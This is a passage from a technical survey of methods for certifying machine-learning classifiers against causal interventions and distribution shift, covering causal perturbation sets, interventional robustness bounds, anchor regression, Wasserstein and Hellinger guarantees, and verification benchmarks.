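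The next choice is how strong a change to allow. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates a change in testing policy. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A shift δ is added to the log-odds of a test, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a patient is tested. With δ = −1, doctors test 50% of the sick and 12% of the healthy.

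Thams and colleagues prefer log-odds because equal changes in probability can mean very different things. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.6 is a modest change, but adding it to 0.0001 makes the event about a thousand times as common. Raising the log-odds by 0.4 changes 0.6 to 0.69 and 0.0001 to 0.00015. They also prove that, for a shift that is the same for all patients, each δ corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate. One can therefore state the bound as, for example, a fall in testing from 20% to 15%. A hospital can compare that figure with its own records, so the bound is easier to justify than an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

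If the shifts for sick and healthy patients are separate and unbounded, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. A general-purpose bound may not exclude this. One alternative method looks for the worst 20% of patients within each disease group. Since doctors test 27% of healthy patients, the method can pick only tested patients from the healthy group and only untested patients from the sick group, which gives the same absurd policy.

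The tester must also decide whether the classifier's answer should stay constant or change with the true label. An intervention can change the label only if the label is the altered variable or one of its descendants in the causal graph. In that case the tester has to recompute the label from the structural equations; otherwise the answer should stay the same.

A classifier can fail badly under an intervention that leaves the label unchanged. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, simulated two binary variables, A and B, that together determine the position of a point. B always equals A in ordinary data, but the intervention makes B random without affecting A. They trained a network to predict A using 40,000 points, only 400 of which came from the intervention. It was correct for 99.97% of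 ordinary points but only 58.56% of points under the intervention. The network had apparently used B as a substitute for A, because B was easier to read from the position. When the 400 points together had as much weight in training as the rest, accuracy was 93.24% on ordinary points and 68.65% under the intervention. A classifier that infers disease from a doctor's decision to order a test takes the same kind of shortcut.

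### Invariance and worst-case performance

There are two ways to judge a model under a set of interventions. One is to ask whether its internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, stays the same when irrelevant factors change. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measure this as follows. Let G_I be the factors that matter, G_J the irrelevant ones, and Z the representation. Fix the relevant factors at g_I, set the others to g_J, and compute how far the average of Z moves:

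‖ E[Z | do(G_I = g_I)] − E[Z | do(G_I = g_I, G_J = g_J)] ‖

The measure then takes the largest value over all g_J and averages it over g_I. A result of zero means perfect invariance. The measure assumes that no factor causes another, so it suits factors such as a tumour and the brightness of a scan, but not age and blood pressure.

The other approach measures performance. Wang and colleagues choose a bad event e, such as a false negative, and look for its highest probability over the altered causal models N′ in the intervention set:

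max P_N′(e)

They also give algorithms that bound this maximum, which they apply to an insurer whose customers may try to game its classifier.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, and the scanner shifts brightness by up to 3 in either direction, with an average shift of zero. One model computes Z = 10 + shift for a scan with a tumour and Z = shift for a scan without one, and predicts "tumour" when Z is above 5. A second model computes Z = 0 for every scan and always predicts "no tumour".

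| Model | Largest movement of Z | Errors at the worst brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Z follows tumour and brightness | 3 | none |
| Z is always 0 | 0 | misses every tumour |

The first model is always right even though it isn't invariant, while the second is invariant but useless. Suter and colleagues also define a score from 0 to 1, which is 1 minus the ratio of Z's movement to its largest deviation when every factor may change. The first model scores 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. The second has no score because both terms of the ratio are zero.

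Measuring invariance is still useful because it can reveal a weakness that correlations miss. Suter and colleagues found a feature, learned from images of simple shapes, that closely followed the size of the shape. Two standard measures of how well a feature tracks a single factor ranked it in the top 18% and the top 33% of features. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changes in the shape's position or orientation could also change the feature's value a lot. They recommend using both types of measure.

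Requiring invariance can also reduce accuracy. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, mark the mechanisms they expect to change and build a predictor without the variables that those mechanisms generate. Its predictions rely only on relationships that hold however much those mechanisms change. Thams and colleagues object that such predictors can be too conservative when the changes are bounded.

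In a simulation of how doctors order tests, the allowed perturbations determine which of two models has the better worst-case accuracy. The first model predicts disease whenever a doctor orders a test, and it is right for 73% of patients. The second, an invariant model, ignores testing. With no other information about the patient, it is right half the time under every testing policy. If the log-odds of testing can shift by up to 2 in either direction, equally for sick and healthy patients, the first model's accuracy never falls below 61%, so it has the better worst case. If the log-odds can shift separately for sick and healthy patients and without limit, the first model's accuracy can fall to zero, and the invariant model is better.

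### Distance bounds on unobserved inputs

An additive intervention has a size, so a tester can put a distance bound on it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define a perturbation set around an individual x as every counterfactual that a small shift can produce:

S(x) = { CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε }

CF(x, Δ) is the individual we get by keeping x's unobserved inputs, adding Δ to the structural equations and recomputing the features. If each unobserved input is an added term in its equation, as U_B is, perturbing x this way is equivalent to drawing an ordinary ball around its unobserved inputs and passing every point in the ball through the equations.

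In one example, savings equal income plus an unobserved input. An intervention that shifts income by Δ₁ and savings by Δ₂ changes income by Δ₁ and savings by Δ₁ + Δ₂. Suppose ε is 1.

| Change in income | Change in savings | Ordinary size | Shift needed | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| +0.7 | −0.7 | 0.99 | (0.7, −1.4) | 1.57 |

The ordinary ball excludes the first change and includes the second, and the causal set does the opposite. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the causal set better represents which people are similar, because income and savings usually rise and fall together.

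For a linear causal model, the link with ordinary distance bounds is exact. If a shift Δ has the effect MΔ, where the matrix M spreads each shift downstream, a linear score with weights w changes by w·MΔ = (Mᵀw)·Δ. The largest possible fall under an ℓ2 bound of ε on Δ is therefore ε‖Mᵀw‖₂. Whether the causal set or the ordinary ball is the harder test depends on the model. A score that adds income and savings can fall by 2.24 within the causal set and by 1.41 within the ordinary ball. If the score subtracts savings from income, it can fall by only 1 within the causal set but still by 1.41 within the ball.

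In principle, the same approach works for a neural network. The tester treats the structural equations as extra layers in front of the network and certifies the combined model against a ball of unobserved inputs. The true label may still change inside the set, as it did for the patient at 70.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues study advice to people a classifier has rejected, for instance for a loan. They prove, under mild conditions, that the least demanding advice that works for an applicant fails for someone arbitrarily similar. It moves the applicant only just across the classifier's boundary, so it leaves no room for error.

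A variable with separate categories, such as race, cannot be shifted by a small amount. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) sets the distance between the categories of such protected attributes to zero. Each person then has a counterfactual twin for every category, with all the downstream effects of the change included. When the perturbation bound is small, the perturbation set consists of a small causal ball around each twin.

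Ehyaei and colleagues trained a classifier to give the same answer throughout this set and tested it on census data. With ordinary training, 21% of people could get a different prediction somewhere in their set at a bound of 0.05. The new method reduced this to 7%, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. Nearly all the improvement came from the twins. The share of people whose twins could get different predictions fell from 18% to 3%, while the share vulnerable to small shifts alone rose from 4% to 5%. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a classifier that is fair to individuals.

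### When the graph is wrong

All of these calculations depend on the graph, and Xian and colleagues object that a suitable one isn't immediately available for every task. Suppose the tester leaves out the arrow from age to blood pressure. Setting age to 70 then changes only age and leaves blood pressure at 125. A classifier that predicts disease only when blood pressure is above 140 passes this test, because both it and the equations give "no disease". With the correct graph, blood pressure is 137 and the patient has the disease, so the classifier fails. Leaving out every arrow between the features gives the ordinary norm ball, which, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out, assumes each feature can change independently of the others.

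A wrong causal graph can also produce implausible populations. Suppose half of all patients are old, and doctors test 80% of the old and 40% of the young. Then two-thirds of tested patients and a quarter of untested patients are old. An analyst who ignores the arrow from age to testing might raise the overall testing rate from 60% to 90% and keep those two proportions fixed. The share of old patients would then rise from 50% to 62.5%, even though testing more patients doesn't change their ages. Thams and colleagues note that one can still compute a worst case over such shifts, but it doesn't describe a plausible change in the real process.

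A tester doesn't always need the whole causal graph. The method of Thams and colleagues requires data on the variables involved and a model of the mechanisms that change, but makes no assumptions about the form of the other mechanisms. For images, it can test changes in how attributes such as age and baldness are related, but it doesn't readily extend to changes in how a given set of attributes produces an image. Sreekumar and Boddeti need to know which variable the intervention alters and what its parents are, but not the rest of the graph. They also need some data collected under the intervention.

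If several causal models are plausible, the tester can include them all. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) represents the possible test distributions with a class of causal models instead of a single one. This protects against choosing the wrong model only if the class includes the true one. A larger class is more likely to include it, but may give a worst case too pessimistic to be useful.

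Another option is to decline to answer when the graph doesn't contain enough information. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the actions of language-model agents against a causal graph. In one test, the researchers hid some or all of the common causes that the verifier could normally observe. It never approved an action it should have stopped, but the rate of correct approvals fell from 32.4% to 17.9% when all the common causes were hidden. In the remaining cases it requested an experiment or abstained. However, the graph still marked where each hidden cause acted, so the verifier could detect the missing information. If a tester leaves out an arrow by mistake, the graph doesn't show that anything is missing.

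## Guarantees against interventions and shifted data

Wang and colleagues define the interventional robustness problem as finding the highest probability that a bad event, such as a false positive, can reach under a set of interventions. They bound this probability for models in which every variable takes one of a few separate values. Because this is a probability of failure, a proof gives an upper bound and a search gives a lower bound, the reverse of the bounds on accuracy.

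The set normally contains every possible probability table for the variables the tester leaves open to intervention. At least one table made up only of zeros and ones always reaches the maximum, but there can still be too many such tables to try them all. One set in the experiments leaves six variables open and contains about 10^36 interventions.

### Bounding the worst intervention

Suppose 40% of the patients at a clinic are healthy (Y = 0), and a quarter of the healthy ones have a certain symptom (X = 1). A referring doctor also flags 20% of all patients (W = 1), independently of X and Y. The classifier answers "disease" if X or W is 1. The method bounds the probability of a false positive in four steps:

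1. Join the classifier to the causal model. The prediction becomes one more variable, with X and W as its parents and a table of zeros and ones that reproduces the classifier's answers. A false positive is now an ordinary event in the model: Y is 0 and the prediction is 1.
2. Compile the joint model into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of an event. Each addition splits the calculation by the values of one variable. Here the circuit computes 0.4 × [0.25 × (0.2 + 0.8) + 0.75 × (0.2 + 0)] = 0.16. The first term inside the square brackets is for patients with the symptom, who get a "disease" answer whatever W is.
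3. For the upper bound, replace every probability in W's table with 1, and replace every sum over the values of W with the larger of its terms. This gives 0.4 × [0.25 × max(1, 1) + 0.75 × max(1, 0)] = 0.40.
4. For the lower bound, start from the original tables and change one row to whatever raises the probability most. Repeat until no single change helps. In this case W's table has one row, and flagging every patient raises the probability to 0.40.

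The two bounds agree, so 0.40 is the exact answer. Every healthy patient can become a false positive.

The bounds don't always agree. Suppose the classifier answers "disease" when exactly one of X and W is 1. If W can't depend on X, the most harmful policy is to flag everyone, and the probability of a false positive is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. But the third step chooses the worst W separately for patients with and without the symptom, which gives 0.40. This is exact if the intervention can make X a parent of W. A circuit that splits on W before X gives 0.30, which is too low if W can depend on X. The algorithm therefore requires a circuit that splits on a variable's possible parents before the variable itself.

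The search can also stop too early. If two changes cause a failure together but do no harm alone, changing one row at a time won't find it. The result is still a valid lower bound, because a specific intervention reaches it.

### The insurance study

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that predicts whether the medical cost of a car insurance claim will exceed a thousand. Its inputs are the customer's age, driving history and make of car. The insurer loses money on false negatives, when the classifier predicts a low cost but the actual cost is high. Customers might hide past accidents, choose a different car, or change the car's cushioning. The table gives upper bounds on the share of all cases that are false negatives and on the share with high costs.

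| Open to intervention | False negatives | High costs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| make of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| make of car and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| all three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The second column helps to explain the first. Driving history has no effect on medical costs in this causal model, so changing it leaves high costs at 7.2%. But the classifier can then miss all of them, because it always predicts a low cost for a customer with no driving history. The classifier doesn't use cushioning, so worse cushioning can't fool it. Worse cushioning does make high costs more common, though, and the classifier misses some of the extra ones. An insurer could fix the first problem by changing the classifier's rule for customers with no driving history, but fixing the second would require information about the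 car's cushioning.

In further tests, the upper and lower bounds were close. The size of a circuit is its number of connections.

| Causal model | Classifier inputs | Circuit size, any order | Circuit size, parents first | Time to compile, parents first | Largest gap between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | 3 | 167,121 | 794,267 | 4 s | 0.0158 |
| Printer faults | 16 | 1.2 million | 52.3 million | 77 s | 0.0028 |
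| Liver disease | 12 | 8.1 million | 123.1 million | 73 s | 0.0000 |

Once the circuit exists, computing either bound takes at most a few seconds, and the same circuit can be reused for many intervention sets. Building the circuit is harder, because its size can grow exponentially with how densely the variables depend on one another. The classifier must also be expressed as a logical circuit, which is possible for models such as random forests and neural networks with binary weights and activations. All the probability tables must be known too, and Wang and colleagues leave uncertainty about them to future work. These requirements put classifiers of photographs well beyond what the method can handle.

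Leaving a variable open also allows the most extreme mechanism for it, such as every customer hiding every accident. A bound on the strength of the change would exclude such cases.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression protects a linear predictor against shifts of bounded strength, and it estimates from the training data what a typical shift looks like. An anchor is a variable that influences the data but that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital or the laboratory batch that a record came from. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, choose the coefficients b of a predictor Xᵀb to minimize

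E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²], where r = Y − Xᵀb.

Here r is the prediction error, and P_A r is the part of it that a linear regression on the anchors A can predict. If the predictor is consistently too high at one hospital and too low at another, P_A r contains that difference. With γ = 1, the formula is ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes errors that vary with the anchors.

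The main theorem is that this sum equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. Each shift v is an additive intervention of the kind described earlier, with one entry for each variable. The set contains every v for which

vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M · E[AAᵀ] · Mᵀ,

where the matrix M describes how strongly the anchors move each variable. The symbol ⪯ means that subtracting the left side from the right leaves a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Roughly, future data may shift in any direction in which the anchors moved the training data, and √γ times as far.

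One of their examples makes the theorem easy to check. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden cause, and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

For a predictor bX, the sum is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)². If future data have a fixed shift t in place of A, the mean squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. The worst error over all shifts with t² ≤ γ therefore equals the sum, and b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) minimizes it. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors.

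| Predictor | b | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 (√5) | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient is the true effect of X on Y. Its error stays constant however far X shifts, but that error is the largest of the three at t = 0 and t = 1. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) likewise notes that causal models often predict poorly when shifts have bounded strength. The causal coefficient isn't always safe against large shifts either. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden cause instead of X, and least squares and anchor regression both outperformed the causal coefficient at every shift strength tested.

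The theorem requires linear structural equations, anchors independent of the noise, and noise whose distribution stays the same in future data. It doesn't require the causal graph, and it allows hidden causes, feedback loops and anchors that act directly on Y. Users also don't need to know the anchors in new data, and *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that they are typically unavailable there.

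The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions that the anchors never moved. If every hospital in the training data used the same scanner, no value of γ protects against a new one. The equality also holds for the whole population, so fitting the coefficients to a small sample adds error. It limits only the average squared error, so the error for one patient can still be large.

### Worst-case estimates for parametric shifts

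For classifiers that aren't linear, Thams and colleagues estimate the worst loss under bounded changes in a mechanism, such as the shifts in the log-odds of ordering a test described earlier. One way to estimate the loss under a shift δ is to reweight the training data. If the shift makes tests twice as common for a kind of patient, each tested patient of that kind counts double. But with a large shift a few patients can get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable, and searching for the worst δ is also hard. Thams and colleagues therefore use a quadratic approximation around the training data:

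E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀQδ.

The vector g and the matrix Q are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at δ = 0, and both can be estimated without reweighting. For a uniform shift in testing, g is the covariance between the model's loss and whether the doctor ordered a test, computed among patients with the same age and disease status, then averaged across these groups. If the model makes more errors on tested patients, more testing will at first raise its loss. Once g and Q are estimated, an efficient algorithm finds the δ of length at most λ that makes the approximation largest.

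The approximation is not a bound. For example, in the earlier simulation, half the patients are sick, doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and the model predicts disease whenever a doctor orders a test. Under a uniform shift δ in the log-odds, the model has the following error rates.

| δ | True error | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 31.0% | 31.4% |
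| 2 | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 99.6% |

The approximation overestimates the error here, but it can also underestimate it. If doctors tested 95% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, the approximation at δ = 2 would be 13.6%, while the true error would be 14.4%.

Thams and colleagues prove a limit on the approximation error for a uniform shift in one variable. The error is at most half of ‖δ‖² times the largest difference between a certain covariance under the training distribution and the same covariance under any distribution on the way to δ. A tester who could calculate that covariance under every intermediate shift would have a strict bound. In practice, the tester has data only from the training distribution, and the reported worst case includes neither this error nor sampling error.

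The method is more useful for finding harmful shifts. In one experiment, an image generator produced faces with attributes such as baldness and lipstick, and a network classified their gender. The shift had 31 parameters and a length of at most 2. The researchers could generate new faces under any shift, so they could measure the true accuracy. On average, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% under the shifts that the quadratic method found, and to 88.9% under those that reweighting found. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96 of 100 simulations and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 for reweighting. In one simulation, its shift also did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

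As with an attack on an image, the 87.4% is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because another shift might lower accuracy further. The quadratic method estimated 86.3% accuracy under its shifts, slightly below the true figure. The reweighting search estimated 82.1% under its shifts, but the true figure was 88.9%, probably because it had chosen shifts for which its estimate happened to be too low. When the length could reach 8, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average.

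### Every distribution within a Wasserstein distance

A tester who doesn't know which mechanisms will change can ask for a guarantee over every data distribution close to the observed one. The tester must define a distance between distributions but doesn't need a causal graph.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the data must move to turn one into the other. If every scan changes by an ℓ2 distance of 1, the original and changed distributions are at most 1 apart. The same holds if one scan in a hundred changes by 100 and the rest stay the same.

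Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, usually measure the movement by its squared length, so that ρ limits the average squared change. For any distribution within ρ of the original, they prove that

expected loss ≤ γρ + E[φ(z₀)], where φ(z₀) = max over z of [loss(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²].

The parameter γ is the penalty for each unit of squared distance that an adversary moves a data point. φ(z₀) is the highest loss the adversary can reach from the point z₀ after subtracting the penalty. The average penalty is at most γρ, so adding γρ to the average of φ gives an upper limit on the expected loss. The inequality holds for every γ, so the tester can choose the one that gives the lowest limit.

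Suppose the loss is z², the average of z² over the data is 1, and ρ is 0.25. For γ above 1, φ(z₀) is z₀² × γ/(γ − 1), so the limit is 2.5 at γ = 2 and 2.25 at γ = 3. The limit of 2.25 is exact, because multiplying every z by 1.5 moves the data by an average squared distance of 0.25 and raises the average loss to 2.25. At γ = 1 or below, φ is infinite and there is no limit.

Finding the maximum inside φ is hard for a neural network, and NP-hard with ReLU units. Sinha and colleagues therefore use smooth units and a γ large enough that the bracket has a single peak, which gradient ascent can reach. A large γ gives useful limits only for small ρ, and they acknowledge that for large changes their training method becomes a heuristic like the others. On MNIST, their γ was large enough for 98% of the training images. For the rest, gradient ascent may stop short of the maximum, which would make the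 computed limit too low.

Extending the bound from a sample to the whole population adds another term, which depends on the complexity of the entire family of networks. Sinha and colleagues warn that this term can make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots. The plotted curve is almost tight near the level of robustness reached in training, but without the term it does not give a guarantee for new data. Applying the inequality to a fixed set of test examples avoids the term, but the result then covers only changes to those examples.

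### Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need to know almost nothing about the model. They use the Hellinger distance H, which compares how probable each input is under the two distributions p and q:

H² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)².

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If a model has an error rate e on the original data, its error rate on any distribution within a distance ρ is at most

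e + 2C√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e), where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²),

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √e.

| Distance ρ | Limit for a model with 1% error | Limit for a model with 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 66.0% |

These limits rise quickly, but a better proof couldn't lower them, because a shift that makes misclassified inputs more common and the others rarer can reach each limit. Raising the misclassified share from 5% to 12.9% this way moves the distribution by exactly 0.1.

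The limits are loose when the tester knows more about the shift than its size. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another, and the two populations are otherwise alike. They are 0.10 apart, so a model with 5% error at the first hospital is guaranteed to have at most 12.9% at the second. In the worst case, all its errors are missed cases, so it misses half the sick patients and has 10% error at the second hospital. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because the limit covers every shift of the same size.

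The formula uses only the error rate, which the tester can estimate from a sample, so it applies to networks of any size. The version for finite samples holds with 99% confidence. Limits have been computed for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, and for language models on two text datasets.

The value of ρ is hard to determine. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance between two real collections of images is largely an open problem, so a hospital can't easily check whether its scans fall within the limit. The distance also ignores how similar two inputs are. If a new scanner adds the same faint mark to every scan, it may produce only images that never occurred before. In that case the distance is 1, and the guarantee gives no protection even if the mark is harmless.

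In a test on artificial data, Weber and colleagues found that their limit was much tighter than two limits based on the Wasserstein distance, including that of Sinha and colleagues. The Wasserstein limits also loosened as the networks grew. The data came from normal distributions, for which both the Wasserstein distance and the distance Weber and colleagues use have simple formulas. With real images, small changes to the pixels can leave the original and shifted data with few inputs in common, and the Wasserstein limits could well be tighter.

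### Smoothing a whole distribution

Random noise can give a Wasserstein guarantee for a network of any size. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, add noise to each input once and classify the result. Unlike the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues, this model takes no vote. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, its accuracy on any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original falls by at most

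ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take two inputs a distance d apart. Their clouds of noisy copies overlap except for a share ψ(d), so the model's chance of being right differs between them by at most ψ(d).
2. Match the original data to the shifted data so that the average distance within a pair is at most ε. The fall in accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs.
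3. The curve of ψ flattens as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

If a model with σ = 0.5 is right on 80% of noisy inputs, its accuracy is at least 72.0% at ε = 0.1, 60.3% at 0.25 and 41.7% at 0.5. This lower bound falls steeply because ε limits only the average change, so an attacker can leave alone the images that are hard to alter or already misclassified and concentrate all the change on the vulnerable ones.

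The distance can also measure a transformation instead of pixel changes. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue values by separate factors, and the distance depends on the logarithms of those factors. A colour shift can count as a small change under this distance even if its ℓ2 size is very large. One version of the model, which uses a single colour channel chosen at random, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size.

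Certifying a whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 noisy samples, about as much computation as ordinary smoothing needs for one image. But the guarantee covers only the randomized model's average accuracy, not its answer for a particular patient, and the same scan may get a different answer on a second run. The method also assumes that an input keeps its label when it shifts, so it excludes interventions that change who has the disease. Kumar and colleagues add that such fixed distances may not suit more complicated shifts, and they leave weather patterns and facial expressions to future work.

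### Neural networks and causal guarantees since 2025

In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) extend causal guarantees to nonlinear models. They describe their method as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind with a guarantee for shifts of bounded strength in this setting. As in anchor regression, the data determine which shifts the guarantee covers. The method first learns a representation of the inputs, so the guarantee depends on recovering the right one. They tested it on simulated data and single-cell measurements.

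The training data may also not contain enough information to determine the worst case. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies bounded shifts when the data only partly determine the model's parameters and the set of shifts. This would apply to the hospitals that all use the same scanner.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) bounds the error in translating a detailed causal model into a simpler one, rather than certifying a classifier's accuracy. The translation is meant to give interventions matching effects in both models, and the bound covers the worst error when the distribution of the unobserved inputs varies within a Wasserstein distance. Sreekumar and Boddeti train neural networks to respect the independence that an intervention creates between variables. Their evidence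 that this helps comes from experiments, which can't rule out worse performance under interventions they didn't test.

A 2026 paper, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, certifies predictions about how a neural network will respond to interventions. Several causal models may fit the network's observed behavior, and a prediction is certified only if all the models that survive testing agree on it. The guarantee fails if the network lacks the structure that all the models assume. In one example, every surviving model predicted that flipping an internal value would change the output, but the output didn't depend on that value because the network had a separate path to the same information. For networks with such a bypass, only about half of the certificates for a single edit were correct. The main audit covered 20 networks, with 25 images for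 each.

Certificates for norm balls work at a much larger scale. In the 2025 verification competition, the winner solved every instance on a network with 138 million parameters, and LipNeXt has deterministic certificates for ImageNet networks with 2 billion parameters. The largest classifier in Wang and colleagues' experiments had 16 inputs, while a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The Hellinger and smoothing methods work with large networks, but they don't distinguish a change in hospital policy from any other shift of the same size.

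The gap is smaller for interventions whose effect on the image follows a known formula. Changing a camera's brightness setting is an intervention on one cause, and *TSS* already certifies ImageNet classifiers against changes in brightness. No such formula exists for a patient's age or a hospital's testing policy, so the tester must first estimate the effect from data, and errors in that estimate can invalidate the certificate.

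## Why certification relies on simplified threats

Most changes to a model's inputs have no known formula like the one for brightness, and the usual argument for certifying against simplified threats starts from this difficulty:

1. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in some set.
2. Nobody can prove such a guarantee without first describing the set mathematically.
3. People seldom understand a real degradation mechanism well enough to describe its results that way.
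4. The proof therefore has to use a simpler set in place of the real one.

Xian and colleagues make this argument briefly, writing that technical evaluations have generally tackled "simplified threats" to obtain statistical guarantees. They add that the guarantees generally need asymptotic arguments, which hold only as the amount of data grows without limit. Most certificates don't need such arguments. Interval propagation uses no data beyond the input being certified, and the Clopper–Pearson bound in randomized smoothing is valid for any number of noisy copies of that input.

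### How well the premises hold

A worst-case guarantee needs a specified set of perturbations. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of Europe's robustness rules, cites a technical report on neural networks that defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, this definition would put every possible image in the perturbation set of every scan, so only a model that gave all images the same label could meet it.

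However, the set can cover a machine's whole operating range instead of surrounding one example. Cersyve, a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, contains networks that mark which states of a machine are safe. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a verifier must prove two properties for every state within given limits. No state marked safe may break a safety rule, and the controller may never take the machine from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state consists of only two to six numbers, so the verifier can cover the whole range without a simplified threat. Other parts of the problem may still be simplified. In a benchmark about keeping a four-rotor drone stable, a small neural network replaces the equations of the drone's motion.

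The argument is stronger for images and text. Realistic scans are a tiny part of all possible images, and nobody can define that part exactly.

The proof needs the shape of the set in advance, but not always its size. Randomized smoothing fixes the shape, an ℓ2 ball, and computes the radius. The shape can also come from data. In a competition benchmark on slanted handwritten digits, a generative network takes a digit and a short list of numbers and produces a slanted version. The verifier checks every list of numbers within a ball. The same design could handle changes that nobody has a formula for, because the generator takes the place of one. But the certificate covers only images the generator can produce, so it misses any real change the generator never learned.

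Xian and colleagues list ten scenarios in which developers should test a model that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. Most involve changes that have no agreed mathematical description, such as the differences between four manufacturers' scanners or a conversation that runs to 15 turns. Usable descriptions already exist for contrast, cropping, typing errors and some imaging artefacts, such as blur.

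Ignorance of the real mechanism only partly explains the simplification, because benchmark designers often simplify mechanisms they understand. MetaRoom, which tests how an image classifier copes with a moving camera, computes each view from a detailed three-dimensional map of the room, so the effect of a movement on the image is known exactly. It then gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. These ranges allow many images that no camera movement produces. The movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A power-grid benchmark varies electricity demand in a way that its designers acknowledge doesn't exactly match physical laws.

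### Practical advantages of a simple set

The other reasons for using simplified threats are mostly computational. The dual norm gives the minimum of a linear function over a ball in one step, whereas finding the minimum over an arbitrary set may require solving a difficult optimization problem each time.

Software has reinforced this preference, and some of the past reliance on simple boxes may reflect what the tools could read. From 2021 to 2025 the competition's standard format for describing problems was VNN-LIB 1.0, which could not express sines and cosines or compare two runs of the same network. The power-grid benchmark's designers therefore had to build the trigonometry into the network. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 supports nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new format.

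Verification takes a lot of computation even for simple perturbation sets. In tests for a new benchmark, the leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 ℓ∞ problems, 10,000 for each of six networks trained for certification. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and those alone would take one machine about 35 days to run in sequence.

| CIFAR-10 network, bound 2/255 | Correct, unchanged images | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
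|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower, but its share of undecided problems is 7.75 points higher. It may be just as robust, with a lower score only because the verifier didn't finish as many problems. A more realistic and complicated threat set would usually leave even more problems undecided.

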